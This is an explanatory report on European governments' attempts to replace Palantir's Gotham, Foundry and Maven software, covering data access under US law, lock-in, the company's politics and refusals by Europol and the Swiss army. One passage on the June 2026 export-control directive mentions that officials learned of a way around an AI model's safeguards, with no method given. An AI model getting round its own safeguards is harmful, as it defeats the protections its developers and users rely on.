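# European governments' attempts to replace Palantir software

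## What Palantir sells and which European governments use it

Palantir Technologies is a US company whose software combines and searches large stores of data. Intelligence services, police forces, armies, hospitals and private firms use it. In 2026 several European governments said they would replace it, mostly with European products, while NATO kept it and Poland bought it. Governments that want to replace it usually speak of digital sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to run and change its essential digital systems without depending on a foreign company or government.

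The investor Peter Thiel founded Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, Joe Lonsdale and others. Karp, who had studied law with Thiel at Stanford, became chief executive. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, began investing in 2005, and US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were early users. Palantir has won more than $2.7 billion in US defence contracts since 2008, according to *Palantir wants to ‘defend the West,’ but the West is wary* (2026), which cites a US government spending tracker.

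### How the software works

Large public bodies tend to keep their records in separate systems, bought at different times for different purposes. A police force may have one database for criminal complaints, another for traffic accidents and a third for the phone records of a single investigation. Verfassungsblog's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (2026) describes how police IT has grown complex over the years while the pressure to analyse data faster and more fully keeps rising. Palantir sells a finished product for this problem.

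An invented case illustrates the steps. Anna Berger, a witness to a burglary, gives the police her phone number, and an officer enters it in the complaints database as 0151 234471. Two years earlier, an "A. Berger" with the same date of birth had a minor accident in a grey van, and the accident register lists the number as +49 151 234471. A third database, which holds call records from a drug investigation, lists it as 0049151234471, without a name. A suspect called it fourteen times in one month. An officer who searches all three systems for the number in the same format will probably find one record and miss the other two.

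Small programs called connectors first link the platform to each source. They either copy the data at regular intervals or leave it where it is and query it when someone needs an answer. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* lists databases, cloud storage and business systems such as SAP as possible sources. Other programs then clean the data. In the example, they rewrite all three phone numbers in one format. The platform records how it produced each dataset and with what logic, so a technician can trace a wrong entry back to its origin.

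The cleaned records still use each database's own tables and column names. The next step maps them onto a shared model of objects and links, which Palantir calls the Ontology. A row becomes an object, such as a person or a vehicle. A column becomes a property, such as a date of birth, and a relationship between records becomes a link. Palantir's *Ontology building* calls the result an operational layer on top of the customer's data that connects it to things in the real world. In the example, the model now contains two persons (Anna Berger and A. Berger), a burglary, a van, a drug suspect and several phones, two of which are linked by fourteen calls.

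Somebody has to decide which kinds of object the model should contain and which database column feeds each property. This is slow work for an organisation with dozens of old systems, and it needs people who know what the columns mean. A new supplier has to repeat much of it.

Software of this kind then looks for duplicates. The three phone entries are identical after cleaning, so they become one phone. The two Berger records share a date of birth and a phone number, so the program either merges them or suggests the merger to an analyst, depending on its settings. Merging can go wrong because phone companies reassign old numbers. If the drug suspect's calls date from when somebody else had this number, the merged record makes a burglary witness look like a dealer's contact.

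The analyst sees a search field and a diagram. A search for Berger brings up the burglary, the van and the phone, and one more click shows the drug suspect on the other end of the calls. Finding these links without the platform would have required requests to several offices. German police forces use Palantir's Gotham, which returns results in seconds, according to DW's *German police expands use of Palantir surveillance software* (2025).

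Permissions limit what each user sees. If the burglary detective has no right to read the drug file, the system can hide the match, or show only that another unit holds something so that the detective can ask for it. In Palantir's platform, resources such as datasets and analyses belong to projects, and Palantir's *Introductory concepts* describes these projects as the boundaries for permissions. Palantir's *The Ontology system* shows a security layer underneath the whole model. Supervisors can use logs of who searched for what to check afterwards whether a search had a proper reason. The protection these controls give depends on the rules the customer sets and on who administers the system.

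AI models are the most recent addition. A language model can turn a question in ordinary words into a search or summarise a long file, and an image model can mark vehicles in a satellite picture. The models work on the joined data, and a customer can in principle exchange one for another. According to Darío García de Viedma, a technology policy researcher at the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, Palantir presents its tools as a way to avoid depending on a model supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but its customers end up depending on Palantir instead. He spoke to the Spanish newspaper infoLibre for its article *Europa busca reducir su dependencia de Palantir*.

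### Gotham, Foundry and Maven Smart System

Palantir sells three products that matter for the European cases. All three use the method described above and differ mainly in who uses them and for what.

Gotham is Palantir's product for intelligence services, police and armies. It links people, places, events and documents from many databases. Police in the German state of Hesse adopted it in 2017 to fight Islamist terrorism. Customers sometimes rename it, which makes it harder to recognise in public documents. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, call it DAR, short for a German phrase meaning analysis and research across databases, according to Eska's *Niemcy odchodzą od systemów Palantira. Tymczasem Polska kupuje go dla armii*.

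Foundry is Palantir's general data platform for companies and civil administrations. Its data are more likely to describe orders, aircraft or hospital beds than suspects. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses it for the Federated Data Platform, which is to connect up to 240 hospitals and health bodies. Data in Foundry are not necessarily less sensitive than data in Gotham, since patient records are among the most sensitive a state holds.

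Maven Smart System, Palantir's military product, combines sensor and intelligence data, detects possible targets and supports commanders' decisions. A NATO official told Politico that it processes huge quantities of satellite images, helps to identify a target, recommends a weapon and calculates the ammunition needed. It can also order new stock automatically. *Euroopa otsib viise Palantiri-sõltuvusest vabanemiseks*, published by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, repeats this description. Most of the European products in this report do only some of these tasks.

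Palantir also sends its own engineers, whom it calls forward deployed engineers, to work in customers' offices. They study how the staff work and what information they use, and adapt the platform accordingly. García de Viedma told infoLibre that such a team can spend months in an office or a barracks, and that no two Palantir customers use the same platform. *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026) cites a documentary film according to which the police in Hesse have had desks for Palantir staff. It also reports that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum of the German armed forces said that company employees operate and maintain Maven at NATO, and that such access to Germany's national data was unimaginable.

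The engineers are part of why the software works well for its users. They also contribute to lock-in, where the money, time and lost function involved in switching keep a customer with its present supplier. After some years, the staff know the tool, the office's procedures depend on it, and the supplier may hold much of the knowledge of how the system fits together.

Several European contracts began in an emergency. France's domestic intelligence service turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of 2015. British use grew during the coronavirus pandemic, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ЕС и НАТО не могут отказаться от технологий Palantir*. On 1 April 2020, Lithuania signed an eight-month contract to use the software for free to handle Covid-19 data, and later that year it agreed to a paid deal worth millions of euros. Its government had hired a former Palantir manager before the paid deal, according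 to LRT's *Lithuania signs multi-million deal after company rep hired by government* (2020). Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, told infoLibre that technology alone does not explain Palantir's success, and pointed to its relationships with governments and its ability to offer something ready-made in a crisis.

### The survey of October 2026

Palantir does not disclose who its European customers are or what they buy. The most complete count comes from a group of journalists in 18 countries, led by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money, who published their results in mid-October 2026. VSquare's *European Countries Spend at Least €1.4 Billion on ‘Dangerous’ Palantir* (2026) explains that they spent several months collecting public documents, questioning governments and, in some cases, filing freedom of information requests. Partners included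 El País in Spain, netzpolitik.org in Germany and The Nerve in the United Kingdom.

Reporters found that at least 11 European countries had signed national contracts with Palantir. This count includes both very small and very large customers, and excludes places where only a regional body has a contract. The armed forces use the software in eight of these countries, and the national police use it in five. Palantir has offices in 14 European countries.

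European governments and EU bodies have spent or committed at least €1.4 billion on Palantir. *Avrupa hükümetleri ve AB kurumları Palantir'e en az 1,4 milyar avro ödedi*, a Turkish account of a survey of this spending, gives the main sums.

| Customer | Sum | Who uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £992 million (about €1.17 billion) | Defence ministry, NHS, a nuclear agency and others |
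| Lithuania | more than €67 million, in contracts up to 2031 | State data agency, customs |
| Germany | €47 million to €86 million | Federal and state police, other public bodies |
| Norway | €52 million | Police, customs |
| Denmark | €28 million | Police |
| Spain | €16.5 million | Defence ministry |
| Italy | €6.2 million | Defence ministry |
| EU Aviation Safety Agency | €4.7 million | The agency itself |
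| Europol, the EU's police agency | more than €4 million | The agency itself |
| Netherlands, Sweden | withheld | Both governments cited commercial confidentiality |

The United Kingdom accounts for more than four fifths of the total. The rest comes to roughly €250 million since 2011, when Palantir says it started working with European governments. Lithuania, which has fewer than three million inhabitants, accounts for about as much as Germany.

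The sums are not strictly comparable. Lithuania's includes future years. For the British health service, Biselli and Kurz separate the about £198 million paid to Palantir for the new data platform by March 2026 from further planned spending, which could bring the health total since 2020 to more than £401 million. *‘A new kind of power’* (Brommersma and Cadwalladr, 2026) therefore refers to contracts worth €1.4 billion, while other versions of the story refer to money spent. Germany's figure is a wide range. The state of Baden-Württemberg alone accounts for €25 million of it, according to *Die Woche, in der Europa Palantir auf die Finger schaut*, a newsletter from netzpolitik.org.

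The true total is higher, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. The sums in the table add up to €1.4 billion, which suggests that the known total includes little or nothing for the Dutch and Swedish contracts, or for France. The missing French amount may be large. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reported that a Bloomberg analyst valued the French domestic intelligence service's contract, which is passing to the French company ChapsVision, at $100 million or more. Reporters learn least about Palantir's work for secret services, and Karp told shareholders in the summer of 2026 that the company supports "clandestine institutions" in Europe.

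A count of contracts also misses use through alliances. NATO has bought Maven for its command structure, where members without their own contract encounter the system. Intelligence services in Austria, Belgium and Israel (which the survey also covered) tried Palantir's software but decided against working with the company.

Spending is an imperfect measure of how much a government relies on Palantir's software. Poland is not in the table, but its government used the software between 2022 and 2025 to record the movements and whereabouts of Ukrainian refugees, including minors. Norway's customs service has worked with Palantir since 2017 and used the company's technology to build a new system. Its IT director, Jan Erik Ressem, said in The Barents Observer's *Norwegian Customs extends Palantir contract despite growing scrutiny* that the service had considered what would happen if US authorities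 demanded its data from Palantir.

Palantir's European business is small. The company expects revenue of more than $8 billion in 2026, and *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) calls Europe a drop in the ocean by comparison. The €1.4 billion total, which covers only public customers and is spread over as much as two decades, equals about a fifth of that one year's revenue. Companies such as Airbus, BMW and BP also use the software. Speaking to shareholders about Europe on 3 August, Karp said "The growth sucks" and added that Palantir keeps up its European business only because its founders believe in the mission.

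This limits what governments can achieve by threatening to leave. Losing Britain would hurt Palantir. Losing a German state's police or the Spanish defence ministry would barely affect its finances, although it might persuade other customers to leave too.

### What governments had announced by August 2026

In early August 2026, Politico's "Europe wants to kick its Palantir habit" reported that European governments were looking for replacements for Palantir. France and Germany had gone furthest. Their security chiefs had announced a plan in July for a sovereign European digital foundation, and both countries' domestic intelligence services had chosen ChapsVision, which makes the data analysis platform ArgonOS. The Spanish government had told state-owned companies to keep Palantir out of future tenders, according to the summary in iPress.ua's *Європа надто залежить від Palantir. Власної цифрової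 альтернативи вона поки не має*. The British government was due to decide in February 2027 whether to end Palantir's £330 million NHS contract.

In the same report, officials who wanted European products admitted that the suppliers were scattered and had not matched Palantir's scale or experience. Philippe Latombe, a French advocate of digital sovereignty, said Palantir's product was very good and addictive, like the sugar in Coca-Cola.

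In October the survey reported that Spain would not renew its only contract, but the intelligence centre of the Spanish armed forces has since reportedly renewed it. Poland has also since agreed to buy Maven for its army. In Germany the move away from Palantir spread from the federal level to the states, where the software was already in daily use. In late November North Rhine-Westphalia announced that its police would replace Gotham with software from the German company Celonis. Digi24's *Palantir susține că poate salva Europa* says Hesse, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg also expect to move to other products, over one to several years.

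## Why governments want to leave, and what Palantir answers

Governments that want to leave Palantir worry more about being cut off by the company than about the quality of its software, as Clubic's *Demi idiots* observes. They also fear that US authorities could read their data, that leaving gets harder each year, and that voters associate the company with Donald Trump. Karp has responded in interviews and letters to shareholders, and Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, has defended Maven.

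### Access to data under US law

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities order providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Suppose a US prosecutor investigating a fraud wants messages that a US cloud company keeps in Frankfurt. The older route is to ask the German authorities for them under a legal assistance treaty, which takes time. Under the act, the prosecutor can instead get a warrant from a US court and serve it on the company. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for the contents of recently stored messages. The company then retrieves the messages from Frankfurt and hands them over without the German authorities being involved.

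US courts were ordering companies to produce records held abroad long before the CLOUD Act. In the 1980s, prosecutors in a drug case served a subpoena on the Miami branch of a Canadian bank, the Bank of Nova Scotia, for records held by its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to produce them. The court held it in contempt, and an appeals court sided with the government. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) concludes from this history that the act mostly confirmed powers that courts had already recognised. A European ban on disclosure may therefore put a company in a difficult position without protecting the data.

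The central clause of the CLOUD Act, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, binds providers of electronic communication services and remote computing services. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper by the law firm CMS, lists email providers, phone companies, social media platforms and cloud storage services as examples, and gives the investigation of serious crime as the law's purpose. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) defines a remote computing service as one that offers storage or processing to the public over a communications network. Palantir comes close to this definition when it hosts a customer's platform in a cloud. When a police force installs a licensed copy on its own machines, Palantir is supplying software,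 and it is doubtful whether the act covers it in that role.

US authorities have other instruments, though. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne examined them for the German interior ministry, and their opinion became public through a freedom of information request. According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, the scholars also pointed to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which intelligence agencies use. They found that US authorities can reach data that a German subsidiary manages in a German data centre if the US parent has ultimate control. Palantir's contract with Baden-Württemberg runs through such a subsidiary, Palantir Technologies GmbH.

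Politicians often use a shorter version of the argument. The Greens in North Rhine-Westphalia (Grüne NRW), for example, say in a motion that the act can give US authorities access even to data stored in Germany. That holds only for data the supplier controls, and the act does not define control. Hemmings and colleagues looked at how US courts interpret that term in other laws. They distinguish legal control, such as a right to obtain the data, from day-to-day control, which is the practical ability to access it. Full control of either kind is usually enough for a court to order a company to produce data. A company with neither is unlikely to have to produce anything. Courts also ask less of a company that is not a party to the case.

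Palantir's German customers rely on this point. In a September 2025 reply, published in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg* (2025), the state's interior ministry said the software would run only on police-owned servers inside the police network. It said Palantir employees cannot enter the data centre unsupervised and have no technical means of taking data out. The ministry argued that even a data request that was lawful under every legal system involved would fail, because Palantir would have no access to the data. A Palantir spokesperson also told the news agency dpa that transferring data to the United States was technically impossible, according to Actualno's *Crime Detection with Palantir’s Artificial Intelligence by the Police in Germany*.

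An order under the CLOUD Act would therefore probably not reach a well-isolated police server, but Palantir still has some access. In the same reply, the ministry said that vetted Palantir staff may enter the technical areas they need for development and repairs, and that the police cannot run such complex products without this occasional help. People who repair a database often see some of its data. A US court would be unlikely to consider that control of the whole system, but a dishonest engineer or a manipulated update could leak data without a court order. The Swiss army concluded that no technical measure could rule out a leak from Palantir's systems, according to fackel's *Swiss Gov't Rejects Palantir, Citing 'Devastating Risks'*.

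Even a European supplier can receive a US order if it has a US subsidiary, because the subsidiary falls under US jurisdiction and must produce any customer data it controls (Inside Privacy, 2019). The Cologne scholars thought that US law could also reach purely European companies if they do relevant business in the United States. A government that changes supplier for this reason should ask the new supplier about its American business, and should still keep the software on the government's own servers.

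### Withdrawal of service

The US government could put pressure on a European government by ordering a supplier to stop serving it, even without reading its data. Deuse (2026), in *German public sector keen to end reliance on US tech*, describes German agencies as potentially open to political pressure and even blackmail because they depend on US software and servers.

Such a stop would probably take effect slowly for software on the customer's own machines. The installed copy would keep running, unless the supplier had to renew its licence. But it would get no updates, so newly discovered security holes would stay open. When the police replaced an old database, the connector to it would fail, and the engineers who know how to fix it would no longer come. Nobody can predict whether the system would remain useful for three months or three years.

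In June 2026 the US government gave Europeans an example of a much faster cutoff. Anthropic, a US company, had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced AI models. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, Americans included. Its other models stayed available.

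The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known software flaws, and it replied that other public models could find them too. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality.

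The US government lifted the block in stages, first allowing Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5 in part, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

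Nachez writes in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5* that the episode revived Europe's debate about technological dependence, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a large language model. Semafor mentioned the episode when reporting that France's domestic intelligence service was leaving Palantir. It is limited evidence about Palantir, because the directive was not aimed at Europe and Anthropic can easily switch off its models, which run on computers it controls. A copy of Gotham in a police data centre is much harder to switch off. The case does show that the US government can act within hours without giving public reasons, and that it does not exempt close allies. An order with the same wording could also stop a US company's engineers from helping foreign customers, or cut off a US language model that a customer has connected to its platform.

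In October 2026 a second dispute followed, over Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine reported that its connections had slowed or failed. SpaceX head Elon Musk wrote that limits on Starshield are "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS", meaning the president. Trump replied that he was not responsible and did not think Musk was either. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) presents these remarks alongside an interview Mosley gave to Reuters on 21 October.

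Mosley told Reuters that Maven has "no kill switches." He said neither Palantir nor the US government can turn the system off remotely, because customers who have bought the software have full operational control of it. According to him, they can run it without Palantir, and many already do. He added that any Palantir staff who help a customer are citizens of that country and have its security clearance.

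This answers the fear of a remote shutdown, though outsiders would need to examine the code and the installation to confirm it. It does not address a slower withdrawal of support. A year earlier, the ministry in Baden-Württemberg had written that its police could not operate Palantir's products without the company's support. The ministry meant Gotham and part of Foundry, while Mosley was speaking about Maven. Both may be right, because software can run without its supplier today and still need that supplier when something breaks.

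Karp was less reassuring than Mosley. In late November he told European journalists that Palantir practically gives its work to Europe. When a reporter from the Danish newspaper Børsen asked whether Europe could lose this charity, Karp agreed and said the reporter was right to point it out, according to CzechCrunch's *Nemáte na výběr, vaše tech scéna je katastrofa*.

### Lock-in

Raw data is the easiest part to move to a new supplier. When the police connect a complaints database to Gotham, the original records usually stay there, in the database, and the new supplier can connect to it too. Documents that exist only in Gotham have to be exported, which a contract can require.

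The work that staff have put into the data is harder to move. In the invented case of Anna Berger, it includes the rule for phone numbers, the link between her and the grey van, and perhaps an analyst's confirmation that the two Bergers are the same woman. A good export can list these decisions, but a competing product stores objects, links and permissions in its own way. Technicians therefore have to map everything again and test whether the results match. They have to do the same for case diagrams, saved searches and access rules. Several thousand officers then have to learn a new tool.

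Colonel Arnel David, who directs the Maven task force at NATO's military headquarters, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that soldiers there were building their own applications inside the platform. They had made fewer than fifty, and he expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. He presented these applications as the system's true value, and for the users they probably are. But NATO would have to rebuild or give up these tools if it left Palantir, and users add more every week.

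Prices can push a customer to commit early. In 2022, Bavaria negotiated a framework contract that other German states could join without running their own tender. Licences would cost significantly more for any state that ordered them after 21 March 2025, and Baden-Württemberg signed on 20 March.

The loss of skill is harder to measure. foo.be's *Sovereignty Is Engineered, Not Procured* argues that once an agency accepts that it will buy difficult software elsewhere, its own teams slowly lose the habit of building. According to the essay, the software is well understood and Europe has engineers who can build it, but Europe lacks stable teams that maintain a product for many years because public money usually pays for temporary projects.

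A European supplier can lock in its customers just as firmly. In *A New Operating System of the State*, Mühlhoff summarises an article he wrote with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier. They argue that a private analysis platform shapes which information officials see and how they come to know things, and they say this is not limited to one provider. A state that moves from Gotham to a French or German product will face the same mapping work when it wants to leave again, unless it negotiates better terms.

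Karp said in November that Europe is replacing Palantir with products that do not work, and that it will end up having to buy his. He advises governments to use proven systems, learn from them and then develop their own. Poland's defence ministry says it wants to do roughly this. But his advice works only if a government that has depended on a supplier for ten years still has the staff and budget to build a competitor, and lock-in tends to use up both.

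### The politics of the company and its founders

In April 2026 Palantir posted on X a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. Readers treated the post as a manifesto. It argued that Silicon Valley owes the United States a moral debt and should help defend it, that the real question about AI weapons is who will build them, and that the disarming of Germany after 1945 went too far. It also described some cultures as regressive. Few software suppliers publish views on the defence policy of their customers' countries, and the post gave Palantir's European opponents statements to quote.

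Desmarais reports in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor* that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, once told investors that the company exists, among other things, to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them". Peter Thiel, who chairs the company, is known for provocation and right-wing views. Karp says he has been a Democrat all his life and calls Palantir's products progressive. But Banner and Backbone's *The 'Philosopher' Who Chose Sides* found that Karp's largest disclosed political gifts, of $1 million each, went to a campaign group that supports Trump and to Trump's inauguration committee.

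Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) draws the most criticism. The company signed contracts worth more than $81 million with the agency between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Palantir wants to ‘defend the West,’ but the West is wary*. Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* later counted about $303 million that ICE had committed on three orders, though the agency may not have paid all of it. One tool, ELITE, reportedly maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the US health department. In 2024 Palantir also agreed to support the Israeli military in what the two sides called war-related missions, and critics connect this with the war in Gaza.

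Parliaments and voters care about these contracts. Michelle Jagtenberg, a Dutch member of parliament, accused Palantir of a racist and anti-democratic ideology and asked her government to end its relationship with the company. In a 2025 German poll reported by Digi24, 68% of voters opposed police use of Palantir's software to link and evaluate sensitive data about citizens. Some of that opposition has little to do with Palantir, because many Germans distrust any police program that searches data on large numbers of people. The Constitutional Court has set limits on such analysis, which apply no matter which company supplies the software.

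Karp defends his software as a restraint on the state. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, he argued that the best protection of private life is a platform with fine-grained permissions and logs that expose misuse. But the customer sets the rules for these controls, so a government that wants its agents to search health records for addresses can set the permissions to allow it. Karp defends military work as deterrence, arguing that an adversary who knows how much pain the weapons can inflict will not start a war.

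Palantir's ICE contracts are poor evidence about the safety of a Frankfurt police force's servers, but they are more useful for guessing what the company would do if Washington demanded something at a European customer's expense. More than 80% of Palantir's $2.3 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from the United States. Mateusz Labuz, a former Polish diplomat who researches cybersecurity at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, told The Times, in comments relayed by Digi24, that a country deciding whether to depend on the whims of a billionaire such as Musk or Thiel has a strategic interest in weighing politics and ideology.

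### Whether the alternatives are good enough

Karp made his strongest claims on 27 November 2026, in a video call from Warsaw after Poland had agreed to buy Maven. He said the people in charge of innovation in Europe were half-idiots or cowards who were replacing Palantir with products that nobody had ever used, built or made to work. If terrorists then struck in Germany or France, he said, the far right would come to power. His main evidence for Palantir's products was Ukraine, which he said Polish officials believe could not have defended itself without them, according to Adevărul's *Șeful Palantir*.

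Some people who do not work for him support parts of this. Lieutenant General Kai Rohrschneider, a German officer at NATO, called Maven's military value enormous because it cuts the time staff spend preparing data, according to Particle.news' summary, *NATO Mobility Chief Praises Palantir’s Maven Smart as Germany Splits on Adoption*. He added that member states may choose other software if it connects to NATO's. A NATO admiral said Palantir had no real competitors. The head of ChapsVision has acknowledged that no European agency uses his product yet and that France's domestic intelligence service will switch to it only in 2028. The German defence company Helsing has not yet launched Clarity, its counterpart to Maven.

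So Karp is largely right that the replacements lack a record in this kind of work, but that does not mean they will fail. Intelligence agencies can hardly have experience with a product they have not been able to buy, and Palantir lacked a record too in 2005, when it began working with the CIA on a forerunner of Gotham. Labuz also doubts that Palantir's lead is as large as its reputation suggests, and says that some of its capabilities are imagined, owing much to public relations.

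The claim about terrorism is impossible to test, because nobody can know whether a particular search tool would have prevented an attack that has not happened. A narrower risk is that during a changeover, analysts working with two systems or an unfamiliar one may miss a connection they would have found before. Governments can reduce this risk by running the old and new software side by side for a time, which means paying for both.

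*Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) describes a choice between proven military software and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Proven software may matter more to an army that expects a war soon. A tax office, a hospital group, or a police force with two years left on its contract has more time to reduce that dependence.

### What the usual safeguards cover

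A government that stays with Palantir, or buys from another supplier, can reduce some of these risks through the contract and the technical set-up. The most common measure is to run the software on its own servers. This keeps the data on site but makes the authority fully responsible for security and operation, at significant cost, according to Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, which advises Swiss authorities.

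Poland says that only its army will hold the encryption keys and servers for Maven. Holding the keys lets the army control who can read stored data. But a program has to decrypt records before it can search them, so the keys give little protection against the program itself or its administrators.

With access to the source code, the customer's experts can look for hidden functions, but they have to repeat the inspection after every update. Verfassungsblog's *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) goes further than source code access for the customer and calls for open systems that independent experts can check and that fall under European law alone.

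Exit terms set how long a customer must stay and what it gets when it leaves. Baden-Württemberg's contract ends after five years, and the state government decided in July 2025 not to use its options to extend it.

| Safeguard | Risk it answers | Risk it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Own servers, closed to the supplier | Orders to hand over data; remote shutdown | Access during repairs; end of updates and support; lock-in |
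| Own encryption keys | Reading of stored or copied data by the supplier or a hosting company | Misuse while the program has the data decrypted; withdrawal of service; lock-in |
| Source code access | Hidden functions; with a right to modify the code, also the end of support | Flaws in later updates; shortage of staff who can maintain the code |
| Exit terms (end date, break clause, data export, help with the move) | Open-ended contracts; loss of documents and analyses | Rebuilding of the ontology and workflows; retraining; lack of a tested replacement |

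## Two earlier refusals: Europol and the Swiss army

Two public bodies had decided against Palantir before the announcements of 2026. Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, used Gotham for about four years, then stopped using it. The Swiss army has looked at Palantir's software several times since 2018 but has never bought it.

### Europol's use of Gotham

Europol obtained Palantir's Gotham through the consultancy Capgemini, with which it signed a contract for a new analysis system in 2012. Capgemini brought in Palantir as a subcontractor. Europol first tested the software in 2016 in Fraternité, a task force it had set up after the Paris attacks, and used it continuously from mid-2017. Most of these details come from the European Commission's answer to a parliamentary question, which *Europol uses Palantir* (2020) summarises.

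The Commission told members of parliament that special staff ran Gotham in a separate, highly protected environment. The staff used it to combine contact lists, travel histories, photos, location data and records of phones near a particular mast. The cases concerned terrorism, and the files covered suspects, their contacts, and businesses such as travel agencies.

By June 2020 Europol had paid Capgemini about €4 million of the €7.5 million the contract allowed. The €4 million includes Capgemini's own services, so Palantir probably received less. The Commission did not say whether anyone used the software between 2012 and 2016. It wrote that no other EU agency used Palantir products, although the EU Aviation Safety Agency had bought some. The Commission may have meant only Gotham.

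The Commission added that Europol could pass its findings to countries outside the EU. Europol has a cooperation agreement with the United States and already worked closely with US authorities on foreign fighters, receiving data that the US military had collected on battlefields. It is therefore unlikely that Europol left Palantir because it feared American access, though sharing chosen files is different from letting a supplier's government see all of them.

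Europol says it ended its Gotham licence in 2021. In *Behind closed doors*, the journalist Zandonini reports that one of the few records Europol has released shows it had considered legal action against Palantir, but he does not say what the dispute was about. Lighthouse Reports' *What is Palantir Doing in Europe?*, a summary of an investigation with The Guardian and Der Spiegel, mentions performance problems in more than one case but does not name the customers. An agency that considers suing its supplier usually believes it has not received what it paid for, so Europol's reasons were probably practical, though the public evidence for this is thin.

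The public record is thin because Europol kept most of the documents secret. A researcher asked for its contracts and correspondence in late 2020. Europol identified 69 documents, released two in full and eleven in part, and withheld the rest, mainly on grounds of public security. The researcher complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff read the documents. In June 2021 the Ombudsman's *Decision in cases 320/2021/DDJ and 599/2021/DDJ* (2021) found the secrecy reasonable for almost all of the withheld passages, because they described technical details of Europol's systems and its working procedures. The Ombudsman criticised how Europol had explained itself to the researcher. Her inquiry was about access to the documents and did not assess how well Gotham had worked.

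It is also unclear what replaced Gotham. Europol had its own analysis platforms, and staff used at least one of them secretly for years, according to CORRECTIV's *They protect the law while breaking it*, which draws on leaked emails and whistleblowers. One platform became the agency's main environment for large-scale crime analysis, but it lacked basic security and data protection safeguards that EU law requires. It is not known whether this platform took over any of Gotham's work, but if it did, leaving Palantir did not make the data safer.

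Europol has also looked at commercial products since then. In January 2024 the Polish company DataWalk, which markets its platforms as alternatives to Gotham and Foundry, presented its tools at a Europol industry event. Zandonini does not report a purchase, but he found a €112 million framework contract for IT services from 2023, probably Europol's largest so far. Framework contracts of this size make it hard for outsiders to see which analysis software an agency uses, just as the Capgemini contract hid Gotham for years.

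### Palantir's approaches to the Swiss government

Most of what is known about the Swiss case comes from Republik, an online magazine in Zurich, and WAV, a group of investigative journalists. They filed 59 freedom of information requests with federal offices, asking for everything that a search for "Palantir" brought up in the government's records system. Most offices complied and four refused. *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), the first of two articles, describes a seven-year sales effort that met with at least nine immediate refusals.

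Palantir received nine refusals, and some offices had contact with the company more than once. The article names at least seven federal bodies that Palantir approached. Five were civilian: the Federal Chancellery, the offices for public health, statistics and information technology, and the office that receives reports of money laundering. The other two were the army and armasuisse, the defence ministry's procurement office.

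Euronews (2026) attributes the nine refusals to security concerns. Republik instead reports that the offices refused because they did not need the software or feared for their reputation.

Palantir had its best opportunity during the pandemic. On 15 March 2020, the day before the Swiss government declared an emergency, the company offered its Foundry software to the head of the Federal Chancellery, and three days later it offered to help for free. Lithuania accepted such help two weeks later, but the Swiss Chancellery referred Palantir to the public health office. Palantir later made the health office an offer for monitoring the vaccination campaign, but the office chose a competitor. Internal minutes show that the office's communications department had objected to Palantir, but the office blacked out the explanation before releasing the minutes.

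The statistics office never answered Palantir's letter. The information technology office held three meetings with the company in 2020 and 2021 and said it had no need for the product. In October 2022 Palantir demonstrated its software to the money laundering office. The office concluded that using it would probably be illegal, because no law allowed such software, whoever supplied it, or the exchange of data with banks that it required.

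### The army's report of December 2024

The army and armasuisse went further than the civilian offices. In 2020 armasuisse asked Palantir for an offer for the military intelligence service's IT system. It rejected the offer for failing to meet a mandatory requirement, which it will not name.
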